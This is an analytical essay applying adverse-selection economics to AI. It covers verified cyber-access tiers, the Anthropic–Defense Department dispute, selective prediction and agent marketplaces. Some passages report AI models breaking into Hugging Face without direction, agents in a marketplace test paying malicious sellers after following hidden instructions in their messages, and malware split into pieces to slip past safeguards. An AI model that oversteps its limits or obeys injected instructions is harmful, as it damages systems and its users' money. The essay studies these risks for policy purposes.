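Blue access made almost no difference on this test because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection, the filters outside the model that screen requests. GPT-5.6 Sol is also trained to refuse the riskiest requests. Blue members benefit on more routine work, such as analysing malware, which the filters often block by mistake.

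The two Red results show that a tier can become more dangerous even when its members stay the same. The share of requests completed rose by two thirds when GPT-5.6-Cyber replaced GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The specialised model refuses less often than Sol but does not always perform better. In one of OpenAI's tests, it did worse than Sol at finding and reporting software flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, an ability that attackers would also value.

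OpenAI has since limited reduced refusals on its newest models to the stricter tier, Red. Its current terms list GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that refuse less for Blue members. GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.2 models refuse less only for Red members, and GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red membership and a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The terms give no completion rates for these models, so the August figures may not apply to them.

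The change is probably a response to more capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Whether verified tiers concentrate risk

People whose requests the public model blocks are the most eager for verified access, and other users gain little from it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. So before any check, applicants are likely to be riskier than the general public. In the security example, 17% of the people are attackers, whereas misuse-prone users sent only 0.1% of requests in the first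 section's example.

Suppose all 600 people apply, and the check accepts 90% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers. The verified tier then has 450 defenders and 2 attackers, so only 0.4% of its members are misuse-prone. But the harm depends on how much each attacker can do, and the table gives hypothetical cases. Its last row assumes that 20 attackers get into a tier that returns only finished outputs, such as patches.

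| What the attackers use | Attackers | Harm each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive model | 98 | 7 | 686 |
| Verified access, for attacks that other models also support | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Verified access, for an attack that no other model makes possible | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Finished outputs only | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The two verified attackers do more harm than the other 98 combined if each does more than 343, or 49 times as much as an attacker with the permissive model. OpenAI's test suggests that a gap this large is possible, since GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 63 times as many advanced requests as the public GPT-5.6 Sol. But more answers don't mean proportionally more damage. Attackers outside the tier can also disguise their requests or use another company's model, and a verified attacker runs a greater risk of getting caught.

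So a verified tier can have the lowest share of risky users and still account for most of the harm. This is more likely when its model can do things that no other available model can, and less likely once permissive models can do them too. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced "threat actors", which suggests that the second-to-last case in the table deserves attention even if it is rare.

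A theft can also do more damage, because the thief gets whatever access the victim's tier allows. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of accounts a thief could target in each organisation. Defense Access has no such limit by default, and on Anthropic's Team plans one approval covers every user. In these cases Anthropic verifies the employer and has to trust it to choose its staff carefully.

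Verified companies might also pass their access on to customers whom nobody has checked. Daybreak members may not use the programme to serve customers, though OpenAI has a separate scheme for partners. Anthropic allows companies to serve customers after a further review, provided that the customers receive only finished work or use a defensive product that they can't direct. These rules address the problem seen with the biology platform.

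Screening users doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions) as well as from misuse. No malicious user directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. If each of the 450 honest defenders ran an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident, the tier would have one about every two years, even with no attackers. OpenAI therefore advises members to isolate their security work from live systems and encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them.

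### Repeated HIV testing in Malawi

Matching markets offer some evidence on whether certification can bring safe people back into the market. *Adverse Selection in the Marriage Market* (Angelucci and Bennett, 2021) studied young women in Malawi to find out whether safe people were delaying marriage because they couldn't tell which partners were safe.

In the model, people can marry early, when a partner's sexual safety is hidden, or later, when it is known. Unsafe people always marry early, since they might get a safe spouse. Some safe people wait. Suppose that, for a safe person, marriage to a safe partner is worth 2 per period and marriage to an unsafe one is worth 1. If half of the early pool is unsafe, marrying early is worth an average of 1.5 in each period, while waiting is worth nothing now and 2 later. Waiting is better for safe people who care more than three times as much about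 the later period as the earlier one. If enough of them wait that the early pool becomes two thirds unsafe, waiting is better for any safe person who cares more than twice as much about the later period, so more safe people wait.

In the experiment, surveyors interviewed 1,505 women aged 15 to 25 every four months over 28 months. They randomly assigned 500 women to be offered a free HIV test after each of the eight interviews, 498 after the fourth and eighth interviews, and 507 only at the end. Women could invite their partners, who then got the same offers. About 45% of partners took part.

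Among women who were unmarried at the start, frequent testing raised the probability of marriage by 26% and of pregnancy by 27%, according to Angelucci and Bennett's summary. In their detailed results, after adjustment for an age difference between the groups, the increases are slightly larger, at about 31% each. Marriage rose by 5.6 percentage points from 18%, and pregnancy by 3.1 points from 10%. The marriage estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

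The effect appeared among women with no history of risky behaviour, as the model predicted. They became 7.1 percentage points more likely to be married, while the estimate for other women was negative and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups is only suggestive, since one that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Offering a single test had no detectable effect on marriage or pregnancy. Angelucci and Bennett compared women who were offered one test midway through the study with women who were offered none until the end, and found small differences that were not statistically significant.

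Frequency mattered because the surveyors stopped testing people who tested positive for HIV and gave them medicine instead. Anyone who kept getting tested must therefore have tested negative before, and a partner could tell this without seeing the results. A partner learns much less from a single visit, since people who turn out to be infected can go once too. Women became more confident that they were free of HIV when their partners tested repeatedly, and less confident when their partners tested once or never.

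The tests also had to be easy to get. If few people get tested, and getting a test means traveling for hours and queuing in public, someone who makes the effort may seem to have a reason to worry. When everyone is offered a test, refusing it looks worse than taking it.

### One-off and continuing checks on AI users

An identity check at sign-up is like a single HIV test because it covers only the day it was done. The account may later fall into someone else's hands, or an employee with access may turn to crime. A provider learns more if users must pass another check each month to remain members.

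Suppose monitoring catches 20% of the remaining attackers each month. After a year, 7% of those who got past the first check are left. Monitoring also removes some defenders by mistake. If it removed 1% of them each month and they never returned, 11% would be gone by the end of the year.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use continuing checks. Anthropic requires members to let it keep data for monitoring, with some exemptions, and can withdraw access at any time. Defense Access members must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they will no longer be able to use keys and will need a phishing-resistant login. The key and login rules mostly confirm that the same person still controls the account, and only monitoring can show whether that person is behaving well.

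Developers can also use monitoring to limit what some users can do with the public model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This restricts suspicious users without making the model worse for everyone else, provided the flags are reasonably accurate.

But misuse is harder to test for than HIV. The tests in Malawi were more than 99% accurate, and people couldn't pass them by behaving well for a few months. An attacker with verified access can do honest work until the day of the attack, and even the attack may look like an authorised test. The Malawian result therefore supports repeated checks only as far as each check can detect misuse, and asking for the same passport every month would add very little.

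In Malawi, partners could also see who kept getting tested, but one AI provider's approval doesn't count with another. Even within Anthropic, a company with several accounts needs a separate application for each. Defenders who use several providers must be verified by each one, and an attacker removed by one provider can apply to the next, unless the companies share what they know.

### The people left outside

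The burden of verification is mostly fixed, so it falls hardest on people who make few requests. If applying imposes a burden equivalent to 300 in the example, a consultant with 50 security requests would face a burden of 6 per request and stay out, while a company with 3,000 would face 0.1. The burden per request would also be small for an attacker planning a long campaign. The entry burden in the disease model creates the same problem.

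Anthropic has made some allowance for small firms. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work. A new firm or a self-taught researcher can't meet these terms, even if they are honest. Individuals who do offensive research can't apply for the higher tier at either company.

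Location and clients can also rule out an applicant. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable proxies for danger, but they describe groups, and a careful defender can't do much about the country it works in. When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations.

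Some defenders will object to the checks on privacy grounds. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that identity checks could discourage people from using Claude, since the company might store a scan of their ID, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* said that an outside firm, Persona, runs the checks and that some jurisdictions treat face measurements as biometric data.

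For companies, the larger concern may be the records of their work, which can include clients' secrets and unpatched flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep these records on infrastructure they control while its automated monitoring still runs. Until then, a defender who values confidentiality highly may prefer an open-weight model, as Hugging Face partly did.

Verification also changes the mix of people who remain unverified. Suppose 400 of the 500 defenders join and the other 100 can't, perhaps because they are too small or live in the wrong country. If these 100 and the 100 attackers send their security requests to the public model, the attackers' share of those requests rises from 17% to 50%. Refusing such requests now blocks one defender for each attacker instead of five, so the provider has more reason to refuse them all.

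Easy verification may also make defenders who remain unverified look suspicious. Angelucci and Bennett similarly argue that avoiding an HIV test is a worse sign when tests are cheap. Their experiment couldn't measure what happened to untested people, because the women who got frequent tests made up only 1.5% of those their age in the district.

There is little sign so far that providers are tightening public safeguards because defenders have moved to verified tiers. Anthropic loosened Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in September, shortly before it expanded verification. OpenAI's latest terms give more reason for concern, because a defender with only Blue access gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as an unverified user. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue members.

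## AI companies, models and agents that choose whom and what to serve

Verification lets a provider turn users away, but the model then answers whoever gets in. People in the disease model decide for themselves how many partners to have. The companies that sell AI models also choose their partners, and AI agents increasingly do too, with some able to pick jobs, products and sellers. Chat models mostly don't, so the comparison fits them less well. They can refuse a request but can't look for a better user.

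### The uses that Anthropic declined

AI companies choose customers through their terms of service, the countries they sell in and the contracts they sign. Anthropic, for example, refuses to serve China, Russia and Iran. The best-documented case involving a contract is its 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than the commercial ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed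 to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. More reliable models could remove the first objection but not the second.

Anthropic wanted to keep the Department as a customer. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave them until 27 February to accept the clause. They refused, declining two uses of the company's models. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Department formally named the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the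 Department switched (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

Courts have disagreed about whether the Department acted lawfully. In August the California court found that it had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the Department's views, although the judge accepted that the Department could choose its own AI vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different law. The majority thought the Department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

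### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Under the terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction is narrower than Anthropic's ban because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. A few days later OpenAI and the Department added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which also covers the use of personal data bought from companies.

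Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified work in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that Google cannot veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. In February, however, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

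| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Deliberate domestic surveillance banned | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
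| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, cleared OpenAI staff | Contract, with filters that the government can ask Google to change |

By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to supply the War Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, military users of Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir, were working with ChatGPT and with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

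### Did the supply become riskier?

In the partner model, when careful people abstain, the remaining pool is riskier. An "all lawful uses" clause could do the same to a pool of suppliers, because permissive suppliers would accept it and careful ones would decline. The Department knew Anthropic's limits and excluded the company because of them, so this isn't adverse selection in the strict sense, which requires hidden information.

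There are fewer encounters when a careful person stops looking for partners, but when a careful supplier leaves, the customer still wants the work done and gives it to someone else.

The replacements' written limits on autonomous weapons are weaker than Anthropic's were, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and couldn't directly see how the Department used Claude. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, with its own filters, and argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce. That argument is plausible for weapons that have to work without a connection. It is less convincing for surveillance, because a filter would have to recognise a prohibited project from individual requests, and companion-app fraud and malware written in pieces have both got past similar safeguards. The publicly known military uses of Claude include intelligence analysis, operational planning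 and cyber operations, all listed by Amodei. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also describes media reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that the company had raised concerns about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. There is too little public information to compare how the military has used Claude with how it has used the replacements, so it is unclear whether the supply became riskier in practice.

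Suppose a customer has 1,000 tasks and a careful supplier declines 20 of them. The careful supplier would fail on 1% of the 980 tasks it accepts, while a replacement would fail on 2% of them. Either supplier would fail on 30% of the 20 declined tasks.

| What happens | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| The customer accepts the limits, and nobody does the 20 tasks | 9.8 |
| The careful supplier gives in and does everything | 15.8 |
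| The replacement does everything | 25.6 |

A supplier that cares only about the number of failures should hold to its limits when the customer has more than a 62% chance of accepting them. If the replacement were just as good at ordinary tasks, it would also have 15.8 failures, and declining could only help. The argument for giving in therefore depends on the replacement being worse at ordinary work, and there is little sign of that here. Michael said military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he would be expected to say so as an official who had just removed Claude.

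The example also shows how a supplier differs from a low-risk person in the disease model. A low-risk person makes the pool safer just by being in it, but a careful supplier is careful partly because of its terms, so staying does much less good if it has to give them up. Some people would add that a company is responsible for its own actions, even if a competitor would do the same thing.

The main argument against Anthropic is about who should decide. Responding to the California ruling for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. This objection would be strong if Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but the California court found that it had no such access. The appeals court's majority replied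 that the Department would also need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train.

The dispute could also affect suppliers that stayed. According to Bot Mutiny, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same designation. If suppliers drop their limits for this reason, the supply gets riskier because their conduct has changed, even if no one else leaves.

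### Refusing a request and ending a conversation

A model's refusals depend heavily on which deployment the user has. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the CDC, a legitimate user, and with outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

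Some models can also end a conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its chat app, for rare cases in which a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for something harmful. The model is supposed to use it only as a last resort or when the user asks. The user can start a new chat with the same model straight away, so ending a chat doesn't shrink the pool of partners available to them, whereas in a matching market a person whose partner leaves has to find another from whoever remains.

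### Answering only the easy questions

A model can also choose tasks. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the task to someone else. Coverage is the fraction of tasks it answers, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

Suppose a system faces 1,000 tasks and fails on 1% of the 800 easy ones and 20% of the 200 hard ones. If it does them all, it fails on 48, or 4.8%. If it does only the easy ones, its coverage falls to 80% and its selective risk falls to 1%, even though it is no better at either kind of task.

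If the person who takes over the 200 hard tasks fails on 10% of them, total failures fall from 48 to 28, so abstaining helped. If that person fails on 30%, the total rises to 68. The system's own record is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether abstaining helped.

The system's abstaining also makes the person look worse. Suppose the person fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. They would fail on 2.4% of tasks if they did all 1,000, but they fail on 10% if they do only the hard ones. That is ten times the system's rate, even though the person fails half as often as the system on both kinds of task. The person's pool became riskier when the easy tasks left it, much as Harvard's generous health plan did when younger employees left.

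In practice a system won't recognise every hard task. If it declined 150 of the hard tasks and, by mistake, 50 easy ones, it would still answer 800, but its selective risk would be 2.2% instead of 1%.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes a breast screening system that decides for each scan whether to rely on an AI model's reading or leave the decision to clinicians. On past British data, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The system uses earlier cases to learn where clinicians tend to do better than the model, so it doesn't hand a scan to clinicians merely because the model is unsure. This protects against the outcome in the example, where the hard tasks go to someone who is even worse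 at them.

A model that sends flagged requests to a weaker model may have an excellent safety record partly because the difficult requests appear in the weaker model's record. Anyone comparing the safety records of two AI systems should therefore ask which requests each one declined or redirected.

### Agents that compete for jobs

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market called AI-Work. The market posts 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds, and each agent can win up to three of them. An agent either bids or skips the round to train. It has a hidden skill level for each kind of job and a public reputation that reflects its recent work. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price, with some random noise. Leaving out the noise, the score is

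reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

An agent that halves its bid can therefore match a rival whose reputation is 59% higher.

Eight language models competed with two simple fixed rules. The table gives averages over ten runs for five of the ten.

| Agent | Reputation (out of 5) | Winning bid as a share of budget | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.34 | 55% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.80 | 74% | 14.2% |
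| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.36 | 73% | 10.9% |
| Fixed rule: bid on the best-paid jobs | 3.33 | 80% | 5.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.68 | 86% | 3.7% |

Reputation was only weakly correlated with market share across the ten agents, at about 0.2. GPT-5 had the second-lowest reputation and the second-highest market share. Price and bidding strategy mattered a lot, so a client in this market can't assume that the busiest agent is the best one.

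This differs from adverse selection in insurance, where people know something about their own risk. The agents can't observe their own skill, so they may bid on work they will do badly, but only because they have misjudged how good they are.

Moral hazard does appear in AI-Work. Under a flat fee, good and bad work pay the same, so an agent gains from skill only later, through its reputation. Agents trained more when Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, but undercut one another and trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices.

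In the disease model, active people count for more in the pool, and an AI agent could be far more active than any person because it can do many jobs at once. In runs with randomly behaving agents, letting each take more jobs gave the agents with the best reputations a disproportionate share of the work. Having more kinds of job spread the work more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount and 1 when one gets everything, was 0.70 with one kind of job and 0.24 with 64. Concentration makes the average job safer if reputations are accurate, but it exposes most clients to any hidden fault in the leading agent.

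In AI-Work's main experiments, the software generates the quality of each job from the agent's skill number, so the results measure how well the models bid, not how well they do the jobs. A fixed formula also replaces the clients, so agents have no dishonest clients to avoid.

### Agents that shop and negotiate

Shopping agents choose for buyers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products and asked them to pick one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. None of the models picked certain brands of stapler.

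The models made mistakes that a careful shopper would avoid. When one product was identical to the others except for a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Position also had a large effect. With eight identical products, the estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% for each if position didn't matter.

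Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with each other over real products such as cars and phones. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget it was supposed to keep secret. The discount depended much more on which model was selling than on which was buying. The average discount differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

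The weaker sellers also closed more deals. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model had above-average deal rates at every budget level, but earned small profits. At the lowest budget, which was 20% below the wholesale cost, any deal had to break either the seller's minimum price or the buyer's limit, so a good agent would have refused, but some agents broke these limits. Zhu and colleagues assigned the pairs, so agents could reject an offer but couldn't look for a better partner. If buyers could choose, they would presumably seek out the weakest sellers, and the merchants with the worst agents would do the most business and might lose money on it.

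### Can agents detect a bad counterparty?

Agents in the shopping study relied on signals that a dishonest seller could fake. They favoured products labelled "Overall Pick" and were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, although the researchers had assigned both labels at random. When another AI system rewrote a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, even though the product itself hadn't changed.

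Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a more direct test, because some of its sellers are malicious. Customer agents describe what they want, business agents send proposals, and the customer agents decide whom to pay. The malicious businesses used tricks such as false credentials, invented popularity and instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models sent all their payments to the malicious businesses when the messages contained hidden instructions. Customer agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality.

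These models are from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. In the shopping study, newer versions already followed simple instructions almost perfectly. But sellers will also have better models, so it isn't clear that buyers will get better at spotting bad sellers.

A reputation system could help agents that can't judge sellers for themselves, but it has to discount old results at the right rate. In AI-Work's baseline runs, each new result reduces the weight of older ones by 15%, so after ten more jobs a failure counts for about a fifth as much as it did at first. Fast discounting suits AI agents because their ability can change suddenly with an update, but it also lets a dishonest agent cheat, do a few honest jobs and start again with an almost clean record.

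### Preferences, instructions and training

The shopping study shows that instructions and training also shape these choices, so they don't simply reflect the agent's own preferences. Telling a model that its user was price-sensitive made price matter more. Training had an effect too, since using a different model with the same instructions changed which products sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one.

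Some habits persist despite conflicting instructions. Telling the shopping models to ignore position made little difference. In the negotiation study, buyer agents with large budgets settled early although they were told to get the lowest price. These habits are better described as side effects of training than as tastes, since nothing suggests that an agent gains anything by choosing products in the top row.

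Claude's use of its ability to end conversations may be the strongest candidate for a preference of the model's own. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks and tended to end abusive conversations in simulations when it could. This too came from training, and Anthropic says it is unsure whether models have interests at all. For adverse selection, who bears the loss matters more than whether the preference is the model's own. A person in the disease model avoids risky partners for fear of infection. If an agent picks a fraudulent seller, its user loses the money, and the agent is only as cautious as its training and instructions make it.

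### When agents pick their own partners

AI systems don't choose their partners when a person opens the chat or a company assigns the work, but an agent does when it picks from a list of strangers and pays one of them. As in the disease model, the share of bad sellers then matters to every buyer, because a buyer whose agent meets a fraudulent seller is harmed. Chat users lack this link to one another, so a novelist loses nothing by sharing a model with a fraudster.

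Suppose a marketplace has 900 honest sellers and 100 fraudulent ones. Cautious buyers tell their agents to use only a marketplace that verifies its sellers, and 400 honest sellers follow them there. The fraudulent share of the old marketplace rises from 10% to 17%, and the next most cautious buyers may then leave too. None of these experiments tested whether buyers would leave this way, so there is no evidence yet of such a spiral among agents.

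If one did start, it could move faster than anything in the history of HIV. Gay men in San Francisco changed their behaviour one at a time, over several years. Many buyers may use the same shopping model, so a single update could change what many of them buy at once. The update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a substantial share of its purchases to different products, though the shopper's request was the same.

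## Who sets the risk and who knows it

In the partner model, people have a fixed type that only they know. An AI model's risk isn't fixed, because its developer chooses much of it through training and safeguards. Knowledge of the risk is also more spread out. The developer knows more about the model than its buyers do, but can still be surprised by its failures. The businesses that deploy the model also know things about their own systems that the developer doesn't.

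### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on extra safety work that would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the developer has to pay for only a quarter of any harm, the work saves it only $25 million. This gives it a financial reason to skip the work, a problem called moral hazard. The developer would gain from the work only if it had to pay for more than 40% of the harm. In the partner model, the pool becomes safer if a high-risk person leaves, but here another developer with the same incentives would probably make the same choice.

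A developer's share of the cost may be smallest for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it has. One with $5 billion in assets that causes $50 billion of damage pays at most 10% of it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives this as one of several reasons a company may take too little care. AI companies are also racing for market share, and competitors can benefit from safety research without paying for it. A serious accident at one company would hurt the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the reputational damage from its carelessness.

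Adverse selection can return once the model is finished. By then the developer has made its choices and knows more about the result than buyers do. Developers usually publish some of what they know. Anthropic, for example, issues a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. But if buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one can't charge more for its care. This makes the moral hazard worse, because the developer has less reason to be careful next time.

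### One flaw in many copies

Two copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so an input that makes one fail will often make the other fail too, whereas two high-risk people in the partner model may differ in whether they are infected.

Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The expected total loss is $10 million a year whether or not the failures are connected, but losses in the worst years are much larger if they are connected.

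| Source of failures | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing more than $20 million | Typical loss in such a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each business fails independently | $10 million | Under 0.2% | A little over $20 million |
| Three models, each used by a third of the businesses, with separate flaws | $10 million | 3% | $333 million |
| One model used by everyone | $10 million | 1% | $1 billion |

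Insurance usually becomes more predictable as an insurer adds customers, because some customers' good luck offsets others' bad luck. But if all the customers use the same AI model, each new one increases the loss that a single flaw could cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. It compares AI agents with employees, who can also fall for scams but can't all be changed at once by a single update.

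The last row of the table is an extreme case, because businesses use the same model in different ways. A flaw that makes an agent delete databases does no damage where the agent can't delete anything. If only one business in five lets its agent delete databases, the shared flaw costs $200 million instead of $1 billion. Developers can also fix every copy they host at once, but not downloaded copies of open-weight models.

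Correlated failure also limits how much a careful buyer can reduce its risk by switching suppliers. In the partner model, someone who moves to a safer pool faces less risk. But if a business leaves a careless software supplier for a careful one and both build on the same AI model, it is still exposed to any flaw in that model that the new supplier's safeguards don't catch.

### Buyers and the market for lemons

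In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created an artificial market to see how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or pass it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

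Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers didn't tell people how many were lemons, but told them after each decision whether the answer was right. They also replaced the ten systems after every round, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others had partial disclosure and saw a test score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly on new cases. Another group, which faced nine lemons, had full disclosure. It also saw the quality of each system's training data, so it could identify the good one with certainty.

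The table shows how often someone who delegated would be right, calculated from this design. The last column shows the share of decisions that people actually delegated across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right when choosing at random | Right when choosing a high score | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
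| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, delegating made sense with three lemons, with six only if people could see the scores, and with nine only if they had full disclosure. People delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted far too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't improve much with practice.

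Partial disclosure didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. This earned them 36 more coins per task (out of a possible 300) with three lemons and 24 more with six, or about one extra correct answer in ten. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins and not statistically significant.

Even with full disclosure, people delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons.

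In Akerlof's used-car market, buyers' suspicion lowers the price until good sellers leave. The experiment fixed the price and the mix of sellers, so it couldn't produce that spiral, but it tested whether buyers react strongly enough to start one. They mostly didn't, and still gave a third of decisions to AI systems when nine in ten of those systems were lemons. A market with such buyers is less likely to collapse, but its bad sellers keep many of their customers.

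The lemons were much worse than most real products, since a coin toss gets half of yes-or-no questions right. Real faults are often rarer and harder to notice, so people may learn about them even more slowly. But a company can test a product for weeks before buying it and keep using one that works, which the people in this experiment couldn't do.

### What developers don't know about their own models

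A developer knows far more than its customers, but two reports from October 2026 describe behaviour that Anthropic had not intended. The first covers a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

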